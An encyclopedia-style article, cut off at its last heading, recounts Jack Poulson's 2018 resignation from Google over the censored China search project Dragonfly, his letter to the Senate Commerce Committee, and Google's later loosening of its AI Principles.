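# Jack Poulson's resignation from Google over Project Dragonfly and the founding of Tech Inquiry

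## Poulson's earlier career and Google's search project for China

Jack Poulson is a computational mathematician who resigned from Google in August 2018 over Project Dragonfly, the company's once-secret project to build a search engine that would meet the Chinese government's censorship and surveillance demands. He told the investigative news site The Intercept that he was one of about five employees who had quit over it. The others remained unnamed. Poulson took his objection to the press and the US Senate, and in 2019 he founded Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that traces contracts between technology companies and governments.

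### From matrix software to Google

Poulson earned a doctorate in computational and applied mathematics from the University of Texas at Austin in 2012. He was then an assistant professor of computational science and engineering at Georgia Tech and later of mathematics at Stanford, according to the biography in the Centre for Investigative Journalism's *Jack Poulson*.

A main product of Poulson's academic work was Elemental, a software library for calculations on matrices (tables of numbers) too large for one computer. Poulson was first author of the 2013 paper that introduced it, which appears in the reference list of *A parallel butterfly algorithm* (2013). Elemental arranges computing processes in a grid and distributes the matrix among them entry by entry. On a grid of two rows and two columns, for example, one process gets the entries in odd rows and odd columns, and the next gets those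 in odd rows and even columns. ScaLAPACK, the older standard library, assigns whole blocks instead. Elemental's processes exchange data almost entirely within their own row or column of the grid. *An Optimized and Scalable Eigensolver for Sequences of Eigenvalue Problems* (2014), whose solver runs on top of Elemental, says the library often outperforms its predecessors. Elemental also saves memory. For a square grid and a matrix with *n* rows, *High-Performance Solvers for Dense Hermitian Eigenproblems* (2012) puts the saving over solvers based on ScaLAPACK at between 0.5*n*² and 2*n*² numbers. With 100,000 rows and eight bytes per number, that is 40 to 160 gigabytes across the whole machine.

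In a 2021 essay in The American Prospect, Poulson recalled doing academic research partly funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Poulson also recalled once raising the ethics of surveillance research with the agency's programme manager, and feeling that doing so in such a competitive field meant volunteering as a troublemaker. Poulson gave three reasons for leaving Stanford: to get away from defence work, to win recognition for writing software, and to earn enough to move out of a small apartment that shook whenever a train passed.

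Poulson joined Google in May 2016 as a research scientist in its research and machine intelligence division. He worked on recommendation systems, which suggest items a user may want, and natural language processing, which uses software to handle human language. Part of this work, called "international query analysis," aimed to make Google's search more accurate across many languages. He worked at the headquarters in Mountain View, California, until July 2017 and then from Toronto.

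### Silence over Project Maven

Poulson had been away from defence work for less than two years when Google's staff learned in 2018 that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that employees signed an open letter against the contract and several resigned. Management resisted at first, then chose not to renew the contract.

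Poulson neither signed nor quit. In the Prospect essay, Poulson's reason is that complaining would have been hypocritical because DARPA had partly funded Poulson's previous job. Poulson was blunter in an undated interview with Lucas Maaser of the International Peace Bureau. Poulson had already had one fight in academia, over public money ending up in private intellectual property, and after that part of the aim was to "still have a career". Poulson added that resigning in protest is harder the second time.

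Poulson could have worried about both career and hypocrisy, but the career worry is a little easier to believe because it is less flattering to admit. The hypocrisy argument is also weak. People who have taken defence funding can still object to a new defence project, and Poulson had by then changed jobs partly to escape such work. In the same interview, Poulson pointed to two options with less personal risk than a public resignation, organising with colleagues and passing material to the press anonymously. The colleagues who organised against Maven got what they wanted without Poulson's help.

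### Google in China, 2006 to 2010

Google had run a censored search engine in China before, launching Google.cn in January 2006. Google (2010) later explained on its official blog that it had believed wider access to information for people in China outweighed its discomfort at censoring some results. At the launch, it had promised to reconsider if conditions got worse. American lawmakers criticized the company at a House committee hearing in February 2006, describing it as a "functionary of the Chinese government".

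In January 2010 Google did reconsider, after discovering an attack on its systems. According to the excerpt of Google's statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A new approach to China*, a primary goal of the attackers was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and Google believed they had failed. Google also found that outsiders were routinely getting into the accounts of dozens of other people who campaigned for human rights in China, though not through a breach at Google. Citing this surveillance and a year of tightening limits on free speech online, the company announced that it would stop censoring. In March it pulled its search service out of mainland China.

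In a first-person article for The Intercept in December 2018, Poulson gave a simpler account, writing that Beijing had provoked the withdrawal by hacking Google's source code repository to reach dissidents' email. He omitted the free-speech half of Google's explanation and Google's belief that the attackers had not achieved their goal.

In 2010, Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who spent part of his childhood in the Soviet Union, said he saw "earmarks of totalitarianism" in China's censorship and surveillance. Poulson told The Intercept in 2018 that the company making that statement was the one he had joined. But Google's position was already shifting when Poulson arrived in May 2016. The next month, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a conference that the company wanted "to be in China serving Chinese users".

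### Project Dragonfly and the leak of August 2018

A handful of executives, including Pichai, began discussing a new censored search engine in 2016, and engineers joined in early 2017, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). The article draws on accounts from four people who worked on Dragonfly. Three were anonymous, and the fourth, Yonatan Zunger, was the first person directly involved to speak on the record. He had been an engineer at Google for 14 years and had since left.

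The public learned of the project on 1 August 2018, when The Intercept published a report based on internal documents marked "Google confidential" and on information from people familiar with the plans. One of these people, who spoke anonymously, cited moral objections as the reason for talking. Google's engineers had built an Android app, in versions named Maotai and Longfei, and had already demonstrated it to Chinese officials. The finished app could launch within six to nine months if Beijing approved. The project was commercially attractive because China had more than 750 million internet users, and the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites, kept most of them from reaching Google's search.

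Chinese law requires internet companies to keep the servers for their Chinese users in China, so Google planned to run the service as a joint venture with a local partner. Much of the concern about surveillance stems from these arrangements. Zunger said he had warned managers that people could face interrogation or detention if the authorities found they had used Google to look for banned information. He and his colleagues concluded in an internal report that Google would find it difficult or impossible to resist Chinese government requests by legal means, or even to tell users what might happen to their data.

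Google did not respond to The Intercept's questions in August. In September a spokesperson described the work as "exploratory" and said the company was "not close to launching a search product in China". But people on the project recalled managers telling them to be ready for a launch between January and April 2019, or sooner. Both accounts could be literally true, since the launch depended on approval from Beijing, which the trade war with the United States was delaying. Still, "exploratory" is an odd word for an app that Google had already shown to the government whose approval it needed. Google never launched the app, and told the Senate in July 2019 that it had terminated the project.

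Few Google employees knew enough about the project to object earlier. The Intercept's *Inside Google's Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018) reported that managers had briefed only a few hundred of the company's 88,000 employees, around 0.35 per cent, or 308 people. MediaWell's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China*, an extract from later reporting, gives a similar figure of about 300, most of them full-time. One source recalled being told to deflect questions from teammates. Three sources said that managers had threatened to dismiss some of the team if they broke confidentiality.

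### Who attests the three disputed features

Most of the criticism of the design concerned a list of forbidden searches, a link between searches and phone numbers, and a special feed of air quality data. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

According to the leaked documents, Dragonfly would remove websites blocked by the Great Firewall from the first page of results and show a notice that some results might be missing for legal reasons. It would return nothing for "sensitive queries" on a blacklist, which would also apply to image search, spelling correction and suggested searches.

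The documents also show how Google's engineers found the websites to remove. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that the firewall did not block and that sent its visitors' searches to Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. The engineers sampled those searches, looked up the websites Google would have returned, and used a tool called BeaconTower to check which the firewall blocked. They compiled a list of thousands of banned sites and built it into Google's search engine for China.

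There are two accounts of the words on the blacklist. The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers*, published on 14 September 2018, reported from newly obtained details that the terms included "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize" in Mandarin. Ten days later, in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee printed in its hearing record, Poulson claimed to "directly verify" the same three terms, along with a very large number of phrases about Xi Jinping and other Communist Party figures. Poulson remembered "human rights" as being in English, a trivial mismatch that, if anything, suggests Poulson was not just repeating the article. The two accounts may still share a source, because Poulson was talking to The Intercept that month and Google's staff had been circulating the evidence among themselves since August.

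The evidence that the search app was linked to phone numbers comes from personal accounts. Unnamed sources told The Intercept that prototypes tied the app to the user's phone number, so that anyone holding the records could trace searches to a person. Poulson's letter also describes a prototype interface through which the Chinese partner company could enter a phone number and see that user's searches. This is a separate and more serious allegation, because a system may log phone numbers without giving a partner such a tool, and Poulson is the only named witness for it. The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018) cites further sources who said the design also tracked users' movements, IP addresses, devices and clicks. In December 2018, Poulson complained that Google's leaders had entirely avoided clarifying what concessions they had made on surveillance.

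The claim about air quality has the least support of the three. Sources told The Intercept that Dragonfly appeared to replace weather and pollution readings with data from an unnamed provider in Beijing, and one of them called the system "essentially hardcoded" to force that data on users. In the Senate letter, Poulson described code ensuring that users would see only "Chinese government-approved air quality data". His December article, however, returned to the vaguer "an unnamed source in Beijing", and nobody else reported more than that. One source feared the readings would be false, and The Intercept noted that Chinese authorities had manipulated pollution figures before, but nobody has produced evidence that these readings would have been false. Dragonfly also had teams adapting weather and sports results for China, which is routine for any local version of a search engine. Forcing users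 onto a single provider would still be a real concession, because they could not have compared the official figures with any others in the app.

Poulson never worked on Dragonfly and, like most of the company, learned of it from the press on 1 August. The knowledge behind Poulson's phrase "directly verify" came later, from source code. All of Google's engineers could read most of its code, and although managers had restricted access to much of Dragonfly, some pieces remained visible. Employees searched for them and shared links, and Poulson read the code through one of these. The code is good evidence of what Google's engineers had written, but weaker evidence of what Google would have launched. Poulson's later wording in The American Prospect, "a potential blacklist", allows for that difference.

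Dragonfly was also connected to Poulson's own work. It was a version of Google's ordinary search engine, and his job was to make that engine better at understanding queries in many languages. The Intercept pointed out that Dragonfly's builders could have used this work without his knowledge or consent, though no document or source shows that they did. Before the leak, Poulson could not have asked whether they had, and those who knew were under orders not to say.

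## Objecting inside Google and resigning

Poulson spent most of August 2018 trying to get Google's management to explain Dragonfly, gave notice on 20 August and left on 31 August. The accounts of his conversations with management come from Poulson himself. BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Quitting Over The Company's Secretive China Search Project* reports that a Google spokesperson declined to comment on individual employees.

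### Two weeks of questions

On 1 August, the day the story broke, an employee who had worked on Dragonfly and had asked to come off the project wrote on an internal forum that it was "just as bad as the leak mentions". Poulson, who described the post in a December 2018 article for The Intercept, then began pressing teammates and managers for an official response. He told BuzzFeed News he was "pretty sure immediately" that he could not stay if the report was true, so he was partly trying to confirm it.

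Other employees were also asking about the project, and managers said they could not share details. One engineer in Switzerland had already changed teams, largely because a vice-president would not discuss it without what amounted to a verbal non-disclosure agreement. The engineer's post appears in BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company's Secret, Censored Search Engine*.

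Management first spoke to the whole company about Dragonfly at a meeting on 16 August. The first two questions from staff were about the project, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. Pichai said that Google was not close to launching search in China and that whether it would was "all very unclear". He promised to be transparent "as we get closer to actually having a plan of record". Brin said he had known nothing about Dragonfly before the leak. Then an official suggested changing the subject because somebody was leaking the executives' remarks in real time. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that an employee stood up and swore at the unknown leaker, and colleagues applauded.

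Poulson said the meeting passed "without any substantive response". This is harsh but fair, because Pichai had offered openness only once there was a plan, when it would be harder for employees to change it. Yet only a month before the meeting, Ben Gomes, the head of search, had told Dragonfly's staff to have the product ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed", according to The Intercept's *Google Executives Misled Staff in Meeting on China Censorship* (2018).

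### The staff letter

Other employees were meanwhile collecting signatures. Their letter called for a "Code Yellow", Google's engineering procedure for a critical problem that spans several groups. A Code Yellow has a responsible executive, a list of goals to meet before it closes, and updates at least weekly. The signatories wanted one for ethics, because they lacked "the information required to make ethically-informed decisions" about their work. They had four demands:

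- an ethics review structure that included rank-and-file employees
- ombudspeople, with employees having a meaningful say in who they were
- enough transparency for each employee to make an individual ethical choice about what to work on
- published "ethical test cases", including assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and a cloud project called Airgap GCP against the AI Principles

The signatories did not ask Google to cancel Dragonfly. Two employees who circulated the letter called the project a threat to free expression but added that "this is not about Dragonfly specifically". They wanted to stop playing "ethics whack-a-mole" with one leaked project after another.

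Reported signature counts differ mainly because the letter stayed open. Bloomberg reported more than a thousand around the time of the meeting, and BuzzFeed News reported over 1,400 the same day. About a month later the count was over 1,700, though The Intercept still gave the figure as 1,400 in October. Even the higher number is just under 2 per cent of Google's workforce, and the petition against Maven had drawn over 4,000 signatures.

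### Staying, waiting, organising or resigning

Organising had the best record of the options open to Poulson. Google had retreated from Maven only two months earlier, after staff organised against it, and The Intercept (2018) reported that some of the same people were leading the new letter. Pichai later played down staff influence over the Maven decision, saying "We don't run the company by referendum", but most of the activists thought they had won.

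Poulson said distance was the reason for not taking part in the protest. Poulson had moved to Toronto for family reasons, was working remotely, and felt "disconnected from any internal organizing efforts". After the August leaks, Google added slightly to this isolation by requiring remote staff to watch company meetings in a designated office room overseen by managers, rather than on their own computers. Distance explains why Poulson did not help lead the protest, but it is a weaker reason for not joining, since the protest ran largely on internal forums and mailing lists. Poulson's resignation letter did ask executives to address the Code Yellow demands.

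Poulson also considered staying and arguing. He would have kept his salary and his access to managers and colleagues, but two weeks of questions had produced very little. He also objected to being complicit "as a shareholder and citizen of the company", and arguing internally would not have ended that complicity. At least one employee refused an assignment to Dragonfly. Doing the same would have done little for Poulson, because he had no such assignment and his improvements to Google's ordinary search engine might have ended up in the Chinese one anyway.

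Some colleagues advised Poulson to wait, since management might still reverse the decision. He told The Intercept that waiting would leave "no chance of changing that decision", whereas resigning first left some chance. Resigning after the launch would have been too late to prevent it, but the leaked plans put the launch at least six months away, so he could have waited several weeks without losing that chance. The better argument for leaving in August was that the whole company was paying attention.

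After talking to managers failed, Poulson submitted his resignation partly to get "a bit more bargaining power internally", as he told Taghabon (2018) in *Google and Censorship*. This led to meetings with increasingly senior managers, but Poulson has not reported any concession, and it is hard to see why Google would have given one scientist's departure more weight than the Chinese market.

Few employees resigned over Dragonfly. In September Poulson estimated that about five people had quit over it, and in 2019 he told Kowitt he was the "sixth or seventh" to cite it as a reason for leaving. BuzzFeed News confirmed through three sources that employees were circulating a list of seven people, including Poulson, who said they had left over a lack of corporate transparency, a slightly broader complaint. A range of five to seven is therefore reasonable, though two of the three figures come from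 Poulson. "It's incredible how little solidarity there is on this," Poulson told The Intercept. He added that the proper response to a serious ethical disagreement was to resign, though he had not done so over Maven.

### The argument of the resignation letter

On Monday 20 August, Poulson posted six pages of objections on an internal network that most employees could read. The document also served as his two weeks' notice. He wrote that he was resigning to avoid "contributing to, or profiting from, the erosion of protection for dissidents", and described Google's plan as a "forfeiture of our values and governmental negotiating position across the globe".

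The second half of that phrase contains the main argument, which is about countries other than China. If Google accepts censorship and surveillance in exchange for access to one market, other governments learn that it is willing to make such trades. Poulson saw an "all-too-real possibility" that they would then make their own security demands, which Google could no longer claim to refuse on principle.

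In the interview with Taghabon, Poulson extended the argument to the United States, where he said the line between a national security threat and protected activism is already blurred. He cited a report that Walmart had used the defence contractor Lockheed Martin to watch labour organisers. He argued that a company that won't defend basic human rights activism, the clearest case, is unlikely to defend contested movements such as Occupy or Black Lives Matter against a government request.

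Other critics also worried about precedent. In November, employees published an open letter warning that Dragonfly would make it easier for other countries to suppress dissent (Fortune, 2018). Six US senators feared the precedent it would set for other companies trying to do business in China without giving up their values.

Poulson's argument was a prediction that was never tested, because Google never launched the product. Some evidence might exist from 2006 to 2010, when Google censored its results for the Chinese government on Google.cn. His argument is plausible but unproven, and it would be much stronger with examples of other governments citing Google.cn when making their own demands.

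### The AI Principles in 2018 and after 2025

The letter's other argument was that Dragonfly broke rules Google had published two months earlier. Google's *AI Principles* listed four areas in which the company would not "design or deploy" AI. These included technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and those that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Poulson cited both, according to a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

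Because the human rights clause concerns a technology's purpose, Google could have made the obvious defense that Dragonfly's purpose was search and that censorship was a legal condition of offering it. The surveillance clause does not depend on purpose, so the link between searches and phone numbers was arguably the clearer breach. It would also have been hard for Google to claim that the rules excluded its search engine, which used AI.

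Google kept calling its work on Dragonfly exploratory, but Poulson told BuzzFeed News that whether the company would ever have deployed it was "almost irrelevant", because Google had promised not even to design such a thing. He argued that once a product is ready to launch, the power to stop it has passed from the engineers to a small group of executives.

Google dropped the list on 4 February 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the change the next day. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained in a blog post that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025). Google's revised *AI Principles* keep the phrase about international law and human rights, but in a much weaker form. Google now commits to using "appropriate human oversight, due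 diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with "user goals", "social responsibility", and principles of international law and human rights.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little strong, since Google still promises due diligence, but the promise doesn't prohibit anything. In February 2025, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) asked Google by letter to justify the revision. The wording was still in place on 24 September 2026, when ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies, captured the page. An employee who objected to a project like Dragonfly today could no longer point to a ban the way Poulson did.

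Quartz (2026) reported that employees were still objecting in April 2026, when they urged Google to reject all classified work for the Pentagon and to create a standing ethics board that included employees. The proposed board resembles the first demand of the 2018 letter. Google has since allowed the Pentagon to use its models for classified work. According to TechRadar, René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security, resigned over that decision and circulated a letter to colleagues.

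### Few queries censored

On the evening before the last day of his notice period, Poulson met with Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research and Poulson's channel to Pichai. By Poulson's account, Dean made two arguments, the first being that Dragonfly would censor only a small number of queries.

Pichai made a similar case in mid-October, when Google finally discussed the project in public (Meyer, 2018, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Finally Opens Up About That Censored Search Service*). He said "well over 99 percent" of queries would need no censoring. He may well have been right, since most people search mainly for ordinary things, and an engine that handled those searches well would have been useful to them.

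Censoring a small percentage of searches can still block a large number of them. A hypothetical Dragonfly with 100 million users, each making three searches a day, would handle 300 million searches a day. If it censored 0.5 per cent of them, it would block 1.5 million a day, or nearly 550 million a year. The average user would have one search blocked every 67 days.

But sensitive searches would not be spread evenly. If one user in a hundred made all of them, those million people would each hit the blacklist 1.5 times a day, in half of their searches. The other 99 million would never notice it, and Pichai's figure would still be true. Every search for a blacklisted phrase such as "human rights" would fail.

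It is also unclear whether Pichai's percentage counted a search as censored if Dragonfly would have answered it but removed blocked websites from the results. Surveillance could also have raised the share of searches that needed no censoring, because people who know that an app ties their searches to their phone number may stop typing dangerous words. Poulson's own reply was that political speech is not "an ignorable edge case".

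### Secret warrants and the say of outsiders

Dean's second argument, by Poulson's account, was that Chinese surveillance is analogous to warrants under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which are secret orders that let the government watch suspected foreign spies and other foreign intelligence targets. In both countries a company may have to hand over data without the user finding out, but the differences matter more. The US government must persuade a judge to issue a warrant. The Intercept noted that companies in China must turn over data to security agencies on request, and that the authorities there routinely target activists and journalists.

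The analogy between American warrants and Chinese demands would not help Google much even if it held. Poulson was already worried about how American authorities treat activists, and a company that cites American warrants to justify meeting Chinese demands could as easily cite its compliance in China to justify doing the same in the United States.

Poulson recalled that many colleagues from mainland China thought only Chinese citizens should have a say in the matter. Poulson told Taghabon that the argument about other countries was critical to "even having standing," because if Dragonfly weakened protection for activists everywhere, it was everyone's business. Poulson could also have argued more modestly that employees have a say in what their own work is for.

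Google's Chinese employees were also divided over Dragonfly. One, who was born in Beijing and had worked for Google in China in 2006, called it naive to expect that the company could fight censorship by returning. The employee asked colleagues to consider what a Chinese partner would gain by letting Google back in.

### The case for Dragonfly

Pichai began his case with Google's mission to organise the world's information. He told staff on 16 August that China has a fifth of the world's people and that he saw no reason why Google's positive effect elsewhere would not extend there. About 500 employees later signed an internal letter, "Dragonfly is Google's Mission, Too", which 9to5Google's *Some Googlers support Dragonfly in opposing letter calling to continue project* describes. They argued that the absence of most Google services from the country with the most internet users contradicted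 the mission. They conceded that the project could "end up doing more harm than good" if Google was careless, but thought that only further work could show whether any version would be good for Chinese users. They added that even if the project failed, Google might learn something about offering other products in China.

The case for Dragonfly is stronger if one compares it with Baidu, which Chinese users already had and which also censors. If Google gave better answers about medicine or engineering, its users would gain those and lose little political information that they could otherwise have found. The same reasoning applies to surveillance, since Chinese companies must also hand over data.

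Brin had rejected this argument in 2010, saying that one can always argue that "a little bit is better than nothing", but at some point a company has to draw a line for moral reasons. Meyer quoted the remark in *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine Are Just Doing As They're Told* (2018). In August 2018, Brandon Downey, a former engineer who had worked on Google's earlier censored engine, published an apology for that work, and hundreds of employees shared it. He did not know how much he had strengthened censorship, but thought the work had benefited only himself and his career. Neither Brin nor Downey showed that Chinese users would be worse off with Dragonfly. John Hennessy, the chair of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said "I don't know the answer to that" when asked whether they would be better off.

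Poulson's main argument is about harm outside China, so the comparison with Baidu does not refute it. Other governments learn nothing about what Google will accept when a Chinese company obeys Beijing. Supporters of Dragonfly needed to answer this argument, and they could not do so by citing Google's mission statement.

The August letter, which had 1,700 signatures, was about transparency, so a supporter of Dragonfly could have signed it. The open letter of November called for cancellation, which makes it a better comparison with the 500 signatures in favour of the project. It had passed 600 signatures by the end of its first week, according to Gizmodo. Most Google employees signed nothing, but the November count probably understates the opposition because signing publicly put employees at more risk.

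### Poulson's last day

On 31 August Poulson worked late to finish handing over projects, then left his badge and laptop in an empty office. The same day, Pichai replied to the six senators who had sent him nine questions about Dragonfly. He answered none of the questions and did not use the word "censorship", according to The Intercept's *Google CEO Tells Senators That Censored Chinese Search Engine Could Provide "Broad Benefits"* (2018).

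Poulson told Kowitt that the resignation also came with a warning: Google might overlook an ex-employee's politics and rehire Poulson for technical skill, but not after anything as "unforgivable" as speaking to the press.

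## Taking the objection to the press and Congress

Poulson ignored the warning about the press within two weeks. He received it during an exit interview, according to his 2019 New York Times article, *I Used to Work for Google. I Am a Conscientious Objector*, and his word is the only evidence for it. If his account is accurate, he gave up any chance of working at Google again by speaking out.

### Why Poulson spoke out

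Poulson had "no intention of speaking with the press", according to Poulson's December 2018 article in The Intercept, until reading an interview with Hennessy, Alphabet's chair, who was promoting his book *Leading Matters*. When asked about Google's return to China, Hennessy replied that "there are forms of censorship virtually everywhere around the world". Dean had said something similar about surveillance days or weeks earlier, so Poulson had reason to think this was becoming the company's standard answer. Hennessy later made the more damaging remark that anybody who does business in China "compromises some of their core values". Poulson opened the December article with that remark, but it played no part in the decision to go public.

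The other reason was Google's silence. Six weeks after the leak, the company had ignored dozens of questions from journalists, according to The Intercept (2018). Pichai had also refused to appear before the Senate Intelligence Committee, where Senator Mark Warner had planned to ask him about China.

Poulson, who had never worked on Dragonfly, had little to add to the documents that anonymous sources had already supplied. But the story lacked a named source, and Poulson could be one by speaking publicly instead of keeping quiet or talking to reporters anonymously. Nobody who had worked on the project spoke on the record until Zunger did in November, so for eleven weeks Poulson was the best-known person willing to vouch for any of the story.

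The interview appeared on 13 September. "What are Google's ethical red lines?" Poulson asked. "We already wrote some down, but now we seem to be crossing those." He wanted the company to state its commitments, a smaller demand than cancelling the project. The Intercept published his full resignation letter on 19 September and ran other stories about Dragonfly that month. *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (2018), a list by the reporter Ryan Gallagher, includes one from 21 September about Google suppressing a memo on plans to track users. This other coverage makes it hard to isolate the effect of Poulson's interview.

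Google began to comment briefly on Dragonfly, with a spokesperson calling the work "exploratory". Slashdot's *Ex-Google Employee Warns of 'Disturbing' China Plans* reports that Gomes, the head of search, told the BBC that "all we've done is some exploration". Two months earlier, Gomes had told Dragonfly's engineers to get the product ready for quick deployment.

### The letter to the Senate Commerce Committee

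On 24 September, Poulson emailed the Senate Commerce Committee, which was about to question Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, at a hearing on consumer data. The letter fills just over a page of the hearing's official record, *Examining Safeguards for Consumer Data Privacy* (2025).

Poulson claimed to "directly verify" four features of Dragonfly. Anyone reading the source code could have seen three of them: the interface for looking up searches by phone number, the blacklist, and the code controlling air quality data. The fourth was "a catastrophic failure of the internal privacy review process", which one reviewer had described as "actively subverted". Code cannot show that somebody misled a reviewer, so at most Poulson could verify that a reviewer had said so. The letter doesn't name the reviewer or explain what happened.

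The Intercept published an explanation on the day of the hearing. According to its sources, privacy reviewers had approved parts of Dragonfly's code after being told that the code did not involve user data. They looked again after the August leak, found that it did, and felt that colleagues had seriously and purposely misled them.

This makes the failure credible, though the reviewers inferred that it was intentional. Zunger later described managers keeping Dragonfly's teams apart and discouraging them from discussing even technical matters. An engineer who knew only one component could have told the reviewers in good faith that it handled no user data. In that case, the blame would fall on the managers who kept the teams apart rather than on the engineer.

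The letter's most useful point for a senator was in a footnote. Google had built its privacy review after a series of failures, such as collecting data from people's Wi-Fi networks and signing users up for a social network called Buzz without their consent. In 2011 it settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, and agreed to maintain a "comprehensive privacy program" for 20 years, with an independent review every two years. If Google's staff had subverted a privacy review, the company might have violated a federal order. Poulson did not argue that the order covered an unlaunched product for users in China, and it may not have.

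The committee's chair, John Thune, asked Google about the FTC order in written questions after the hearing. Google had paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle allegations that it had violated the order. Google replied that every product launch had to pass a privacy and security review, and that three outside assessors had found that its programme was working. Neither Thune nor Google mentioned Dragonfly in this exchange.

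Poulson made three requests of the senators:

- to press Enright to respond to an open letter from 14 human rights organisations
- to ask how Google was meeting its privacy commitments under the AI Principles and the Global Network Initiative, a body whose member companies make commitments on free expression and privacy
- to protect future whistleblowers by guaranteeing "ethical transparency and oversight across Silicon Valley"

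A senator could have dealt with the first two in a few minutes of questioning. The third would probably have needed legislation, and Poulson proposed none. The letter also warned that Google's leaders were going to clamp down on the kind of internal investigation that had exposed Dragonfly, but it did not ask the Senate to stop the project.

The human rights groups, which included Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, had written to Google on 28 August. They warned that Dragonfly could make the company complicit in human rights violations, and asked it to disclose its position on Chinese censorship and any safeguards it was putting in place. The Intercept reported that Google "stonewalled" them. Poulson was therefore asking the committee to get an answer that the groups could not.

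### The hearing of 26 September 2018

The six witnesses at the hearing came from AT&T, Amazon, Google, Twitter, Apple and Charter. Consumer groups had complained beforehand that they had no witness on the panel. Poulson did not testify either, and the committee printed the letter in an appendix.

Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, raised the link to phone numbers and the human rights groups' letter, which at least partly met Poulson's first request. But the letter was a month old and the press had already reported the link, so Hassan could have asked the same question without reading Poulson. Enright gave Hassan, the Republican Cory Gardner and then Ted Cruz much the same answer, according to The Intercept's *Google Executive Declines to Say If China Censors Its Citizens* (2018).

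Cruz, a Texas Republican, drew the most information from Enright. He read Google's 2010 statement that self-censorship in China was "a non-negotiable legal requirement" and then asked whether the reports of a new search engine were accurate. Enright said Google was "not close to launching a search product in China" and that it was unclear whether it ever would. Cruz asked whether Project Dragonfly existed. Enright said Google had many internal projects and that a privacy hearing was not the place to speculate about product launches. After Cruz said this was not an answer, Enright confirmed that "there is a Project Dragonfly."

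VentureBeat noted that this was apparently the first time anyone from Google had publicly confirmed the name. Asked whether the project was a search engine for China, Enright said he was "not clear on the contours" of what it covered. Cruz had read out Google's opinion on Chinese censorship minutes before, but when Enright was asked whether China censors its citizens, he said he was not sure that he had "an informed opinion".

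Enright also said that if Google were close to launching, his team would be "very actively engaged" in a privacy review. This suggested that the review was still to come, but Google's privacy staff had begun reviewing Dragonfly in January 2017, and according to The Intercept, other reviewers had since approved some of its code. Enright may not have known this, in which case his assurance meant little.

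Cruz next compared two staff protests. More than 3,100 employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, and 1,400 had signed the August letter about Dragonfly. He asked Enright whether it concerned him that over twice as many had protested against working with the US military. Enright said he was encouraged that employees could voice their concerns. He could have given a better reply, which was that the two totals don't measure the same thing because the August letter had not asked Google to cancel Dragonfly. Cruz spent the rest of his time on whether Google's search results favoured one political party.

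### Pence's demand and Pichai's testimony

In the weeks after the hearing, Vice President Mike Pence said in a speech that Google should "immediately end development" of Dragonfly because it would strengthen Communist Party censorship and compromise the privacy of Chinese customers. In his December article, Poulson credits Enright's evasiveness with provoking Pence's statement. That is possible, but the only evidence Poulson offers is the order of events.

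When Pichai defended the project publicly in October, he called it an experiment, which confused people working on it. "This was run with 100 percent intention of launch from day one," one of them told The Intercept.

On 27 November, amid protests that Amnesty had organised in several countries, Google employees published their open letter calling for Dragonfly's cancellation. *Google Employees Revolt Against Censored Search Engine for China* (Morris, 2018) reports that the letter began with 36 names, including some senior engineers. In his December article, Poulson complained that discussion of Dragonfly kept drifting from "concrete, indefensible details toward the vague language of difficult compromise", and asked Pichai to engage honestly with the compromise that Hennessy had admitted.

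Pichai told Congress on 11 December that "right now" Google had no plans to launch a search engine in China, but he would not rule out launching one in the future. Congress had now questioned two Google executives about Dragonfly and learned that the project existed and was not about to launch.

### What the privacy team said

The Intercept's article of 29 November allows a partial check on the claim of a "catastrophic failure". In January 2017, Google had assigned Zunger to produce Dragonfly's privacy review. He and his colleagues, six to eight people across the privacy and security teams, wanted to know whether the system would withstand state and non-state hackers, whether users would control their data, and whether the system might lead them to reveal things about themselves unintentionally.

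Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, heard this list at a meeting. "I don't know if I want you asking those questions," he replied, according to Zunger. Zunger said Beaumont wanted the review to be a formality that deferred to his views of the product. The team wrote more than a dozen pages anyway. Zunger planned to present them to Pichai and other leaders, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. When it took place in late June 2017, nobody told him or the security team, and he believed this was deliberate. He was already leaving for another job, and said he would otherwise probably have resigned in protest.

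Three anonymous sources corroborated Zunger's account of Beaumont's attitude. Caesar Sengupta, a Google executive, replied on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security". He said he had worked on Dragonfly but, as Gallagher (2018) pointed out in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, did not mention his leading role. Zunger's account is stronger because it is detailed, on the record and supported by others. Zunger also did not oppose Google's return to China, and still hoped that Dragonfly could become something "genuinely positive and valuable" for people there.

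Even so, Zunger does not confirm Poulson's charge. He described executives resisting a review in 2017, before he left, while Poulson's reviewer was apparently complaining that engineers had given false information about code. Zunger's account makes the later complaint easier to believe because it shows what Dragonfly's managers thought of privacy reviews, but the evidence for that complaint still comes from Poulson and unnamed sources.

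### How Dragonfly ended

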